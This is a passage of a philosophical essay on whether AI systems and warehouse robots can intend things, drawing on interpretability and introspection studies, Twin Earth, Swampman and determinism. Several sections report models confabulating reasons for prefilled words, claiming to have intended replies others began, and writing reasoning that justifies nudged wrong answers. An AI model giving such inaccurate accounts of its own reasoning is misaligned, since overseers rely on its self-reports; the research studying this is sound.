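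Maar and colleagues found planning even in models with only a billion stored values, which are small by current standards. This makes the original result more credible, but it also shows that this sort of planning takes little computation. They also found it in models without post-training, which are arguably just guessing how somebody's poem continues. If the supervisor guesses that a poet will end a line with "rabbit", she doesn't intend the line to end that way. Unlike her guess, the model's guess helps to produce the word, but it is not obvious that this makes it an intention.

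Post-training may bring models closer to intending. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible tokens. H is 0 if the model is certain, and about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The researchers had five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions, and each model was least uncertain when it read its own. A version of one of them without post-training showed almost no such difference. Given an open-ended request, post-trained models had also largely settled on a topic before the first word, and they became less certain if someone started the answer on a different topic.

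G. and Lindsey describe the settled topic as a "cached intention". It resembles Bratman's idea of being settled on something, but low uncertainty can also come from familiarity. Someone hearing a familiar tune is rarely surprised by the next note, but she doesn't intend it. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was.

### Owning and disowning a word

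If a model holds a plan, it may be able to tell whether its output fits that plan. Lindsey (2026) tested this on several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it had not meant to.

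The model could have worked out that "bread" was not its own word by rereading the sentence and judging it an unlikely reply, or by drawing on what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread, subtracted its average activations for a hundred other words, and added the difference to its activations for the original sentence. The model then accepted "bread" as its own more often, and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

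| What Lindsey implanted | When | How often the model disowned "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Usually |
| "Bread" | Before the reply | Less often |
| An unrelated word | Before the reply | More often than with "bread" implanted |
| "Bread" | After the reply | No similar drop |

He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and appeared only when he altered layers around the middle of the network. The models could still copy out the original sentence, so he had not overwritten what they had read. He concluded that some models check a reply against their earlier predictions of it, which he also calls their prior "intentions".

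The model's answer therefore depended on an internal state that existed before the word. But even if this implanted state was an intention to say "bread", it did not cause the word to appear, because Lindsey had typed the word in. By Davidson's standard, the model had not said "bread" intentionally, so its claim to have meant it was false.

Lindsey stresses that the abilities he found are unreliable. He used very few wordings, and the states he implanted may have meant something to the model besides the word he chose. Later studies support some of this caution. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, detected more of the words inserted into its replies when the question explained how this could happen and what signs to look for, and fewer when the question did not mention the possibility. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably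 Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question and found that they claimed to have intended about a quarter of the replies that someone else had begun for them.

There is also some doubt about what the models detect. In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the thought about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Those models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even accurate detection involves a model representing its own states, since the model might only be sensitive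 to irregularities, much as a person can feel that a step is the wrong height without thinking about her own mind.

These criticisms apply less strongly to the "bread" experiment. Implanting an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so it mattered what the state represented. Extra training can also improve performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that learned to notice up to 95.5 per cent of injections and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not met in that training. But the training may have installed a mechanism just for this task, in which case the results would be little evidence of what models can do without such training.

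### Whether a model can mean anything by its words

Someone can intend to produce a word without intending to tell anyone anything. The man in Searle's Chinese room intends to hand out a certain squiggle, but he means nothing by it. Philosophers call the intention to get something across to an audience a communicative intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue:

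1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have such attitudes.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes that she means that. Most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention settles what she said. On their view, the intention need not be conscious or something she could put into words, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she said what she did.

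They support the second premise by describing how models work. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the F train and wants to pass this on, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

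Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a speaker's words can refer to something the speaker knows almost nothing about. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano, and a website wrongly tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from such people, through the text it learns from, so its "Peano" may refer to Peano too.

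Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, but they think it could be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models lack it.

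Jumbly Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning to avoid relying on the model's intentions. In Millikan's view, a word has a function because earlier uses of it were useful to speakers and hearers, so people kept reproducing it. Grindrod argues that a model's words can inherit functions from this history, so they can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states. If he is right, "I'll take the north aisle" may be meaningful when A outputs it, but its meaning would not be evidence that A intends to go north.

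Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise seems hasty. A model may start with one list of numbers for "bat", but its later layers combine that list with information from the rest of the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active in the steps leading to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If something inside the model stands for Texas and explains its answer, the model comes close to having an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it.

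They have a strong reply, though. A community could have a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same stored values and outputs as one trained on English. So the internal workings of a model trained only on text cannot settle whether its "Texas" features are about Texas. There is a stronger case that the features of A's model are about things in the world, because its outputs move a physical machine down an aisle and input from the cameras affects what it outputs next.

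A program trained only to predict tokens might still have beliefs, and intentions based on them. In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann point out that natural selection favours survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals with beliefs because tracking the truth is often useful. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text, and they argue that whether models do this is largely an empirical question. They also tested two methods of reading beliefs from a model's activations and found that both failed in basic ways, for instance on statements containing "not". So researchers may be asking a sensible question without yet having a good way to answer it.

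### Words, behaviour and internal states

A model's own account of its intentions is the weakest evidence. People are used to hearing fluent language only from other people, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare our readiness to find a mind behind such language with seeing faces in clouds. They note that even the phrase "ChatGPT says" invites us to imagine a speaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had estimated the rough size of the sum while separately working out the last digit. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what determines its answers. Maar and colleagues note that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it.

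A model's behavior when circumstances change is better evidence. The engineer can put a charger in the south aisle, or block the north one, and see what A does. Maar and colleagues did something similar with verse. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new ending. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading up to that rhyme.

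Behaviour can mislead in a way peculiar to language models, because their earlier output becomes part of their input. Suppose A keeps heading north after the south aisle becomes slightly better. It may have a lasting internal plan, or it may reread "I'll take the north aisle" at every step and follow it. The engineer could delete that sentence and see whether A still goes north. If A turns round, the plan was stored in that sentence. A may still have had an intention, since people rely on written lists too, but the engineer would know where to look for it.

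Altering an internal state gives the most direct evidence, because it shows that the state affects what happens next. This method still depends on the other kinds of evidence, since researchers name a feature "rabbit" after seeing which texts activate it and what the model does when they change it. An engineer would have a strong case that A had an intention if she altered one state in A just before it output "I'll", and A then chose the south aisle, reserved the lift at that end and found a way past a crate. The published experiments on planning involve much simpler tasks.

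### Which accounts of intention the findings support

Dennett's account is the easiest to satisfy. Treating Claude 3.5 Haiku as if it wanted to rhyme predicts much of what it writes. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise counts a system as an intentional agent if doing so best explains its behavior. Ward and colleagues' causal test could show which outcome a model was acting for, but not that the model was committed to any outcome.

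The findings show only part of what Davidson's account requires. They show that internal states cause the words that fit them, but Davidson also required a belief and a pro-attitude. A feature for "rabbit" is neither of these by itself, and nobody has shown that the model wanted its line to rhyme. It is also hard to tell from experiments on single words whether a model has the large network of beliefs and desires that Davidson required.

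Bratman's account fits the rhyme experiments better, because the planned word guides the choice of the words leading up to it. But a planner, on his account, also resists reconsidering and rejects incompatible options, and the experiments did not test whether a model does either. A plan that lasts for one line of verse is a small example of commitment. To credit A with an intention to take the north aisle, a judge would need to see a similar commitment last through a whole delivery.

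It is harder to judge whether models meet Castañeda's requirement of a thought like "I shall do it". When a model disowns "bread", it outputs "I", and its answer depends partly on its own earlier state. But G. and Lindsey found that when a model reports that someone else began its reply, it uses a different mechanism from the one that makes it more certain when reading its own text. They also found that it uses the reporting mechanism only when the question comes up. This does not look much like a single point of view from which the model both acts and reports, although people's reports about themselves may not come from a single mechanism either.

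None of the experiments bears on whether the models are conscious, which Lindsey says he did not set out to investigate, or on Searle's claim that running a program is never enough for understanding. They also don't address the view that a commitment is something others can hold you to. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment requires a place in a practice where people challenge one another's claims and bear the consequences, and that no finding about a model's internal states could show that it has such a place. By this standard, A commits itself to nothing when it outputs "I'll take the north aisle". If the dispatcher relies on the sentence and sends a forklift down the south aisle, the people who run the warehouse must answer for any collision.

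## In what ways two machines can be duplicates, and when duplicates intend different things

Suppose the judge has decided that robots A and B can both intend things. She can now ask whether B, a copy of A, could have meant to go the other way, as the supervisor said. The answer depends on what A and B have in common, and on whether a machine's intentions depend only on what is inside it.

### How much two duplicates can share

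Machines of the same make are design duplicates, meaning that engineers built or trained them to the same specification. Their memories may still differ, so that machine A's map shows a pallet where machine B's shows an empty floor. Their controllers may also differ if they were trained from different random seeds. No theory of intention implies that such machines must intend the same things.

Program duplicates run the same program with the same stored values. If those values include everything the program is working on, such as the latest camera image and the list of commitments, then the two robots have identical records, even if B stores them on older chips. Physical duplicates also have identical hardware, down to the charge in every memory cell. No factory could make two robots this alike, but imagining them is a good way to test whether an intention depends on anything outside the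 machine.

Two machines that match perfectly for only a moment may still intend different things. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers discusses a case that the philosopher Justin Fisher published in 2007. Cosmic rays hit the brains of one species, the pulselings, every hundredth of a second, and their brains need these pulses to work. Another species has brains that work only without the pulses. Fisher argues that the brain of a pulseling who is driving a car could match, for an instant, the brain of a member of the other species who is playing the saxophone. Presumably they intend different things. Chalmers accepts this, and suggests comparing only things that are also disposed to pass from one internal state to the next in the same way. A robot that took its timing from a transmitter in the warehouse ceiling might be like a pulseling, so anyone judging two machines only from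 a snapshot of their memories should also ask what keeps each one running.

Most arguments about duplicates assume this further likeness and change something outside the duplicates. Two physical duplicates can differ in their surroundings, including the kinds of things within reach, and in their histories. The wider world can also differ, even in the habits of people neither duplicate has met.

### Fetching water on Twin Earth

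Content is narrow if it depends only on what is inside the thinker, and wide if it also depends on the thinker's surroundings or history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates this dependence with mosquito bites. A surgeon could make a mark that looked exactly like a mosquito bite, but it would not be one, because no mosquito made it.

The best-known argument for wide content comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different chemical, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that the word "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even when its speakers were exact duplicates. Someone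 who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and finding out which liquids are the same may take a great deal of research. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been wrong.

Putnam was writing about words, and he thought it absurd that his duplicate's psychological state could be "one bit different" from his own. In *Other Bodies* (1982), the philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument to mental states. When Adam on Earth says that he hopes there is some water within twenty miles, he hopes for water. His counterpart on Twin Earth has dealt only with the other liquid, so he hopes for that liquid instead.

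The same reasoning applies to intentions. Suppose A is in a warehouse on Earth and B, its physical duplicate, is in a warehouse on Twin Earth. Neither has any information about chemistry in its memory. Each receives the instruction "Fetch some water", reserves the lift and sets off for the tank. If Burge is right, and if the robots' records are about anything in their own right, A intends to fetch water and B intends to fetch XYZ. They therefore need to fetch different liquids to succeed. If someone had filled A's tank with XYZ, A would come back with a full bucket but would have failed to do what it intended, while B would have succeeded by fetching the same liquid.

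Some philosophers reply that XYZ would be another kind of water, since chemists counted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as water when they discovered it. Cohen (2008) answers that heavy water had been in the Earth's pools all along, at about one part in 6,500, so the chemists had learned something about the water they already knew, whereas XYZ only resembles it. This seems a fair answer, and Burge thinks that elms, mackerel or aluminium could replace water in the example anyway. He suggests aluminium partly because people contain a lot of water, so a person on Twin Earth could hardly be an exact physical duplicate of a person on Earth. For robots, water is a better example than aluminium, because A probably contains plenty of aluminium and no water.

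Paul Boghossian's example of Dry Earth is more awkward for Burge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its inhabitants are duplicates of us who have the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes and comes out of their taps. Boghossian thinks that believers in wide content have to say implausible things about what these people are thinking of. Engineers could do something similar to B by feeding it simulated pictures of a water tank. If B had worked in a real warehouse until yesterday, it might still intend to fetch water because of its past. If it had always been in the simulation, it would be hard to say what it intended to fetch.

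Philosophers remain divided over whether mental content can be wide. In a 2009 poll, 51.1 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that it can, and 20 per cent favoured the view that it is narrow.

### What other people mean by a word

A thinker's surroundings include other people, and Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that how these people use words can affect what the thinker thinks. Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years. The man knows a good deal about it but wrongly believes it can spread to the thigh. When his thigh begins to ache, he tells his doctor he fears his arthritis has lodged there. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man gives up the idea.

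Burge then asks us to imagine that the man's body and experience had been the same up to that conversation, including the words he heard and said, but that his community had also used "arthritis" for other ailments, including the one in his thigh. The word would not have meant arthritis there, and he could hardly have picked up the idea of arthritis from anywhere else. So he would have had no fears about arthritis. He would have feared, correctly, that he had some other condition.

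If the man then asks for treatment, what he intends to get treated also differs between the two situations. A similar case involves two robots, A and B, whose language models picked up the word "crate" from dispatchers' messages. They work for different companies, and both are disposed to count plastic boxes as crates. At A's company only wooden boxes are crates, while at B's plastic ones are too. Each robot outputs "I'll fetch a crate" and comes back with a plastic box. By Burge's reasoning, A intended to fetch a crate in its company's sense and fetched the wrong thing, whereas B did what it intended.

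Many people would rather say that both robots did what they intended and that A used the wrong word. The philosopher Tim Crane makes this reply about arthritis, arguing that the man's dispositions are the same in both situations, so he has the same belief in both but expresses it badly in one. Davidson, who had once believed that arthritis had to be caused by calcium deposits, raised a related objection. Suppose that he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both said that Carl had arthritis. Someone reporting this to a doctor trying to make a diagnosis would have to add that Davidson had an odd idea of what arthritis was. Davidson concluded that he and Arthur did not have quite the same belief.

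Neither reply is decisive, but it seems important that Burge's patient accepted the doctor's correction. He was trying to use the word as other people use it. A judge could test whether A does something similar by telling it, "That isn't a crate." If A then brings a wooden box and revises its other records about crates, there is some reason to say that it intended to bring a crate in its company's sense all along. If it keeps bringing plastic boxes, its company's usage seems to have little to do with what it intends.

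### A duplicate with no past

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman recognises nobody, since he has never met anyone before, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. If so, he has no intentions.

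Suppose lightning turned a heap of scrap metal into a physical duplicate of A. The duplicate would enter the north aisle just as A does, but Davidson would deny that it intended to. In his view, any machine would need a history of dealings with the world before it could intend anything, though he did not say how long that would take.

A factory copy differs from the scrapheap robot. If an engineer loads all of A's stored values into a new robot, the new robot has never been near an aisle, but real aisles helped produce those values when A drove along them. A defender of Davidson might say that the copy's records inherit their connection to the aisles, much as Lucy's use of "Peano" inherited its connection to the mathematician. Someone stricter could insist that each machine has to learn for itself. This disagreement has more practical importance than the one about the scrapheap robot, because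 engineers routinely copy software, while scrap never assembles itself into a robot.

Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, replied that Davidson had conflated two claims: that Swampman cannot remember his house, and that he cannot mean *house* by "house". The first is uncontroversial, because remembering requires a past. But if meaning *house* by "house" required remembering where one's house is, nobody could sincerely ask where he lived. Davidson denied that Swampman means anything because Swampman had not learned his words in the right circumstances. Ludwig pointed out that if learning a word requires consciously recognising its meaning, then people have learned very few of the words they know. If it only requires causes that leave someone disposed to use the word correctly, then Swampman meets the requirement as well as anyone else.

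Ludwig also supposed that he himself was such a duplicate and had come into existence at the end of his paper's first sentence. He would then be wrong to think that somebody had invited him to write the paper, or that he had a wife, colleagues and friends. Many of his descriptions, such as "the man I met last Friday in my office", would fit nobody. But he found nothing incoherent in the idea that he would still be thinking. He took this to show only that a duplicate *could* have thoughts, and said that whether it would is an empirical question. The exercise is less useful for the scrapheap robot, because we do not know whether the robot has a point of view to imagine.

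Philosophers who tie content to history do not have to rely on intuitions about Swampman. Davidson said that his own argument needed no science fiction. He argued that if only sightings of the moon cause someone to have a certain thought, it is probably the thought that the moon is there, and that without such connections no one could work out what anyone else was thinking. Ruth Millikan, who held that meaning depends on functions acquired in the past, also denied that an accidental double would have beliefs or intentions. Such philosophers can add that we are tempted to credit Swampman with thoughts because everything else we have met that behaves as he does has had a past.

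Still, an interpreter who watched the scrapheap robot from its first minute could soon connect its states to the aisles in front of it. She would find that one record appears whenever its cameras face the north aisle and also steers the robot there. By Dennett's standard, the robot would intend things straight away. History may be a good guide to what a state is about, but it may not be the only thing that can make the state about something.

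### What duplicates have in common

Even if A on Earth and B on Twin Earth intend different things, they reserve the same lift at the same moment and steer round the same obstacles, and it would be strange if this had no common explanation. Jerry Fodor proposed that their states share a narrow content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a function from contexts to wide contents. Call the function n. Then

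n(Earth) = to fetch water,

n(Twin Earth) = to fetch XYZ.

Both robots contain n, and the rest of what each intends depends on its planet. Similarly, people in different buildings who follow the instruction "Leave by the nearest exit" go through different doors.

It is hard to say what n is by itself. Until we specify a planet, no outcome counts as success, so n is not yet an intention to do anything in particular. Burge's view counts against wording it as "fetch the clear, drinkable liquid found around here", because he denies that "water" works like "here". On his view, if A travelled to Twin Earth and received another order for water, it would still be an order for H₂O, whereas "here" would now refer to Twin Earth.

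*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) offers another way to describe what the robots have in common. Egan argues that a theory of computation identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes and the method it uses, whatever its states represent, so physical duplicates are also computational duplicates. To explain how the computation helps a creature see or find things in its normal surroundings, theorists say what the states represent, and for this they usually need wide content. So A and B do the same computation, which amounts to fetching water in one place and XYZ in the other.

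Egan illustrates this with an example adapted from Martin Davies. One creature's visual system contains a component, the "visex", that works out depth from the difference between the images in its two eyes. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical component, the "audex", that works out some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would behave any differently, and nothing else in their heads would change. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same mechanism, and that what the mechanism represents depends on the system around it. She prefers this classification because it lets one theory cover both.

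Christopher Peacocke objected that a theory of pure calculation could never explain why someone has a belief *about* something. Egan replies that the calculation does explain this when combined with facts about the creature's normal surroundings, and that an explanation of content need not already mention content. This suggests that the judge should compare A's program and stored values with B's to predict where A's wheels will take it. To say what A was trying to fetch, she also has to look at the building and perhaps at A's past.

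### Whether a gate computes AND or OR

Egan holds that surroundings affect what a device represents but not which mathematical function it computes. The claim about functions is doubtful for the logic gate in A that computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage an engineer counts as 1. The gate's two truth tables are as follows.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
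|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is the truth table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both are correct descriptions of the same gate, because of a law of logic:

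x AND y = NOT ((NOT x) OR (NOT y)).

To say that both of two statements are true is to deny that either is false.

A defender of Egan could describe the gate purely in terms of voltages, as a device whose output is high exactly when both inputs are high. That description holds wherever the gate is, but it does not specify which of the two functions the gate computes.

Surroundings do settle whether a gate helps to make a robot cautious or reckless. Suppose A has a sensor on each side that sends the gate a high voltage when that side is clear, and a high output from the gate lets the wheels turn. A will move only if both sides are clear. In another robot, an identical gate is connected to sensors that send a high voltage when they detect an obstacle, and a high output cuts the power. That robot will stop only if both sides are blocked.

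We still can't tell from this whether the gate in A computes AND or OR. One engineer lets 1 stand for "clear" and says that A goes if the left is clear *and* the right is clear. Her colleague lets 1 stand for "blocked" and says that A stops if the left is blocked *or* the right is blocked. They agree about when A will move. A philosopher who ties content to function might favour the colleague, on the grounds that the sensors' function is to signal obstacles. But if that function comes only from what the engineers wanted, it is as derivative as the meaning of the state in Dennett's coin checker. Once the judge knows how the voltages are connected to the aisle and the wheels, the choice between AND and OR seems to be a matter of notation. She can say what A is doing without choosing between them.

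### "I" and "this"

Physical duplicates can also seem to intend different things simply because they are in different places. Suppose A and B are perfectly alike and stand in matching bays, each in front of its own box. Each intends to lift "this box". A lifts one box and B lifts the other, just as they intended.

Burge discusses a similar case. Alfred correctly believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If a rotten apple that looked just the same had been in its place, his belief would have been false, although nothing inside him would have been different. Burge thinks that Alfred's belief would still have had the same content and that he would only have applied it to a different apple. By this reasoning, A's and B's intentions have the same content, but A and B apply it to different boxes. This difference is smaller than the one on Twin Earth, where, if Burge is right, the contents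 themselves differ.

The word "I" works similarly but is more closely connected with action. The American philosopher John Perry described in 1979 how he once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The sack was in Perry's own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and dealt with it only when he thought "*I* am making a mess".

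Perry concluded that we should distinguish what someone believes from the state in which he believes it. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" believe different things, because each belief is about a different man. But they are in the same kind of state, which is why each looks in his own trolley. Similarly, A and B are in the same kind of state when each is set on "my lifting this box", which is why they make the same movements. But they intend different things, because each intention is about a different machine and a different box.

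David Lewis gave a different account in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis inferred that they lack a kind of knowledge other than knowledge of facts about the world. He proposed that the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as living on the coldest mountain. If we extend this to intentions, A and B have intentions with the same content, because each intends to have the property of lifting the box in front of oneself.

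Ludwig claims that on *any* view a physical duplicate of him would have some different thoughts, because the thoughts it expressed with "I" would be about itself and not about him. This follows from his definition of content as something that settles whether a thought is true without our having to ask who is thinking it. Lewis gave up that requirement, so he could say that Ludwig and the duplicate have the same thought. Ludwig and Lewis do not disagree about anything that happens in the bays. The robots intend the same kind of act on different boxes, and whether we call this "intending the same thing" depends on why we are asking. A programmer who wants to know whether the robots will move alike can say yes, but a dispatcher who wants to know which box will be missing from the shelf should say no.

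### Where the difference has to lie

Intentions can still be physical even if physical duplicates can intend different things. Davidson explained why by comparing mental states to sunburn. Two people's skin might be in exactly the same condition, although the sun burned one of them and something else burned the other. Only the first is sunburned, but her sunburn is still a condition of her skin. In the same way, an intention can be a state of A's circuits even if what makes it an intention to fetch *water* is partly outside A.

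Philosophers distinguish two versions of supervenience here. Write I(x) for all the physical facts about the inside of x, E(x) for all the physical facts about everything else as it stands in relation to x, including the past, and M(x) for what x intends. Local supervenience is the claim that

if I(A) = I(B), then M(A) = M(B).

Twin Earth is a counterexample to this if Burge is right about it. Global supervenience says that whole worlds which are alike in every physical respect are alike in every mental respect. Applied to a pair of robots, the idea is that

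if I(A) = I(B) and E(A) = E(B), then M(A) = M(B).

Suppose this is true, and that A and B are alike inside but intend different things. Then E(A) and E(B) must differ. On Twin Earth, they differ in the liquid in the tank. For the scrapheap robot, they differ in the past. In the crates example, they differ in the noises that people at the two companies make and the boxes those people are looking at when they make them. Every difference in wide content between internal duplicates therefore requires a physical difference outside them. With "this box", that difference may be only that there are two boxes.

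The table shows whether A and B could intend different things on each theory. Each column adds to the likenesses in the columns before it. The answers assume physicalism and leave aside "I" and "this".

| What fixes the content of an intention | Same design | Same program and stored values | Same internal physical state | Same surroundings too | Same history too | Same wider world too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
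| Internal organisation alone | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Internal physical make-up | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Internal make-up and present surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Past dealings with the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The usage of a community as well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A functionalist who looks only at how a machine's internal states are organised would accept the first row. Searle would accept the second, because he thought content was in the head and the same program might run on hardware that lacks the powers needed to intend anything. Davidson belongs in the fourth row and Burge in the fifth. Ludwig does not fit into the table, because he thinks philosophy cannot tell us whether physical duplicates share even thoughts that do not involve "I".

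The robots in the warehouse have the same dispatcher, aisles and company vocabulary, so the lower rows will seldom matter to a judge. They might matter if B had come second-hand from a hospital. Usually she will find an ordinary difference in the stored values, such as a pallet that appears on only one robot's map. Wide content also could not explain why B went south when A went north, because in all these stories the duplicates make the same movements and differ only in what they are trying to do by making them.

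A dualist might deny even the "No" in the last column. He could hold that two robots were physically alike inside and out, but that only one had a mind, or that their immaterial minds were set on different aisles. Other dualists believe that laws of nature tie minds to physical systems. They would expect perfect duplicates in our world to have the same intentions, though they would say the laws could have been different. Chalmers, a dualist about experience, thinks that the pulseling and the saxophonist, whose brains match physically, differ in what they are experiencing, and that this difference is internal but not physical.

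The judge could not check a more radical dualist's claim by examining the robots' present state, because every instrument would show the same reading for both. The difference could be observed only if an immaterial mind turned the wheels, and then the robots' physical states would not have determined which aisle they took.

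## Whether the same input and the same physical causes can give different outputs

Suppose the judge sets immaterial minds aside. The log shows that A and B received the same instruction, yet A went north and B went south. Physical causes may still have fixed each robot's route, because the instruction was only one of them. The others included what the robot had in its memory, how hot its processor was, which other programs it was running and exactly when the message arrived.

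Any of these could change the route. Suppose the planner has 50 milliseconds to compare aisles and then takes the best one it has found. If B is backing up its map at that moment, or has slowed its processor to keep cool, it may score only the south aisle before time runs out.

Let s be a robot's complete internal state, and let i be everything that reaches it from outside during one step, including heat and radio interference as well as the dispatcher's message. The robot is deterministic if there are functions F and G that give its next state and its output o:

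sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ, iₙ),

oₙ = G(sₙ, iₙ).

If A and B share F and G and have the same s and i, they must produce the same output. Their next states will also be the same, so their outputs will continue to match for as long as their inputs do. If their states differ, they may produce different outputs even when i is the same for both. For example, G might give "north" for a robot whose map shows a pallet in the south aisle and "south" for one whose map shows a clear floor.

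The same applies to agents, which are programs in which a language model plans, calls other software and acts on the results. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) count an agent's goal, conversation, memory, available tools and surroundings as parts of its state. Someone who types the same request twice may therefore start two different runs, because something such as a database or the time of day may have changed.

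So if two robots respond differently to the same instruction, we should first look for a difference in s or in the rest of i. The only other possibility is that no such F and G exist, and whether they exist is partly a question for physics.

### What physics leaves open

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its most famous statement. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could analyse this information. It would know the past and the future with certainty. At noon it would know which aisle B would take at one o'clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power for this, but determinism does not require predictability.

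Repeatable behaviour gives determinism some support. Even a tossed coin lands the same way each time if experimenters control the toss precisely enough. Unrepeatable behaviour is weaker evidence against it. On a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle, two shots in almost the same direction soon follow completely different paths, because each collision with the obstacle magnifies the difference between them. A record of which quarter of the table the ball was in every 30 seconds would look random, but a record of its position to within two centimetres ten times a second would not. The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded that for some processes no number of observations could decide between strict laws and chance, although others dispute this.

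The usual reason for rejecting determinism is quantum mechanics. For a radium atom, the theory gives only the probability of decay within a given time, and on the usual view no fuller description of the atom exists. However, the theory's basic equation, the Schrödinger equation, describes how a system's wavefunction changes and involves no chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Determinism* mention proofs that this change is deterministic for most systems that physicists would consider realistic. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what else happens during a measurement.

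Suppose again that A and B each choose an aisle with a detector of radioactive decay, and that A goes north and B south.

| Interpretation | What it adds to Schrödinger's equation | How A and B came to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | A measurement makes the wavefunction jump at random to one outcome | By chance, perhaps from exactly the same physical state |
| Bohm's theory | Particles always have definite positions, and a second law fixes how they move | Their particles started in different positions |
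| Many worlds | Nothing | Each robot takes both aisles, in different branches of the world |

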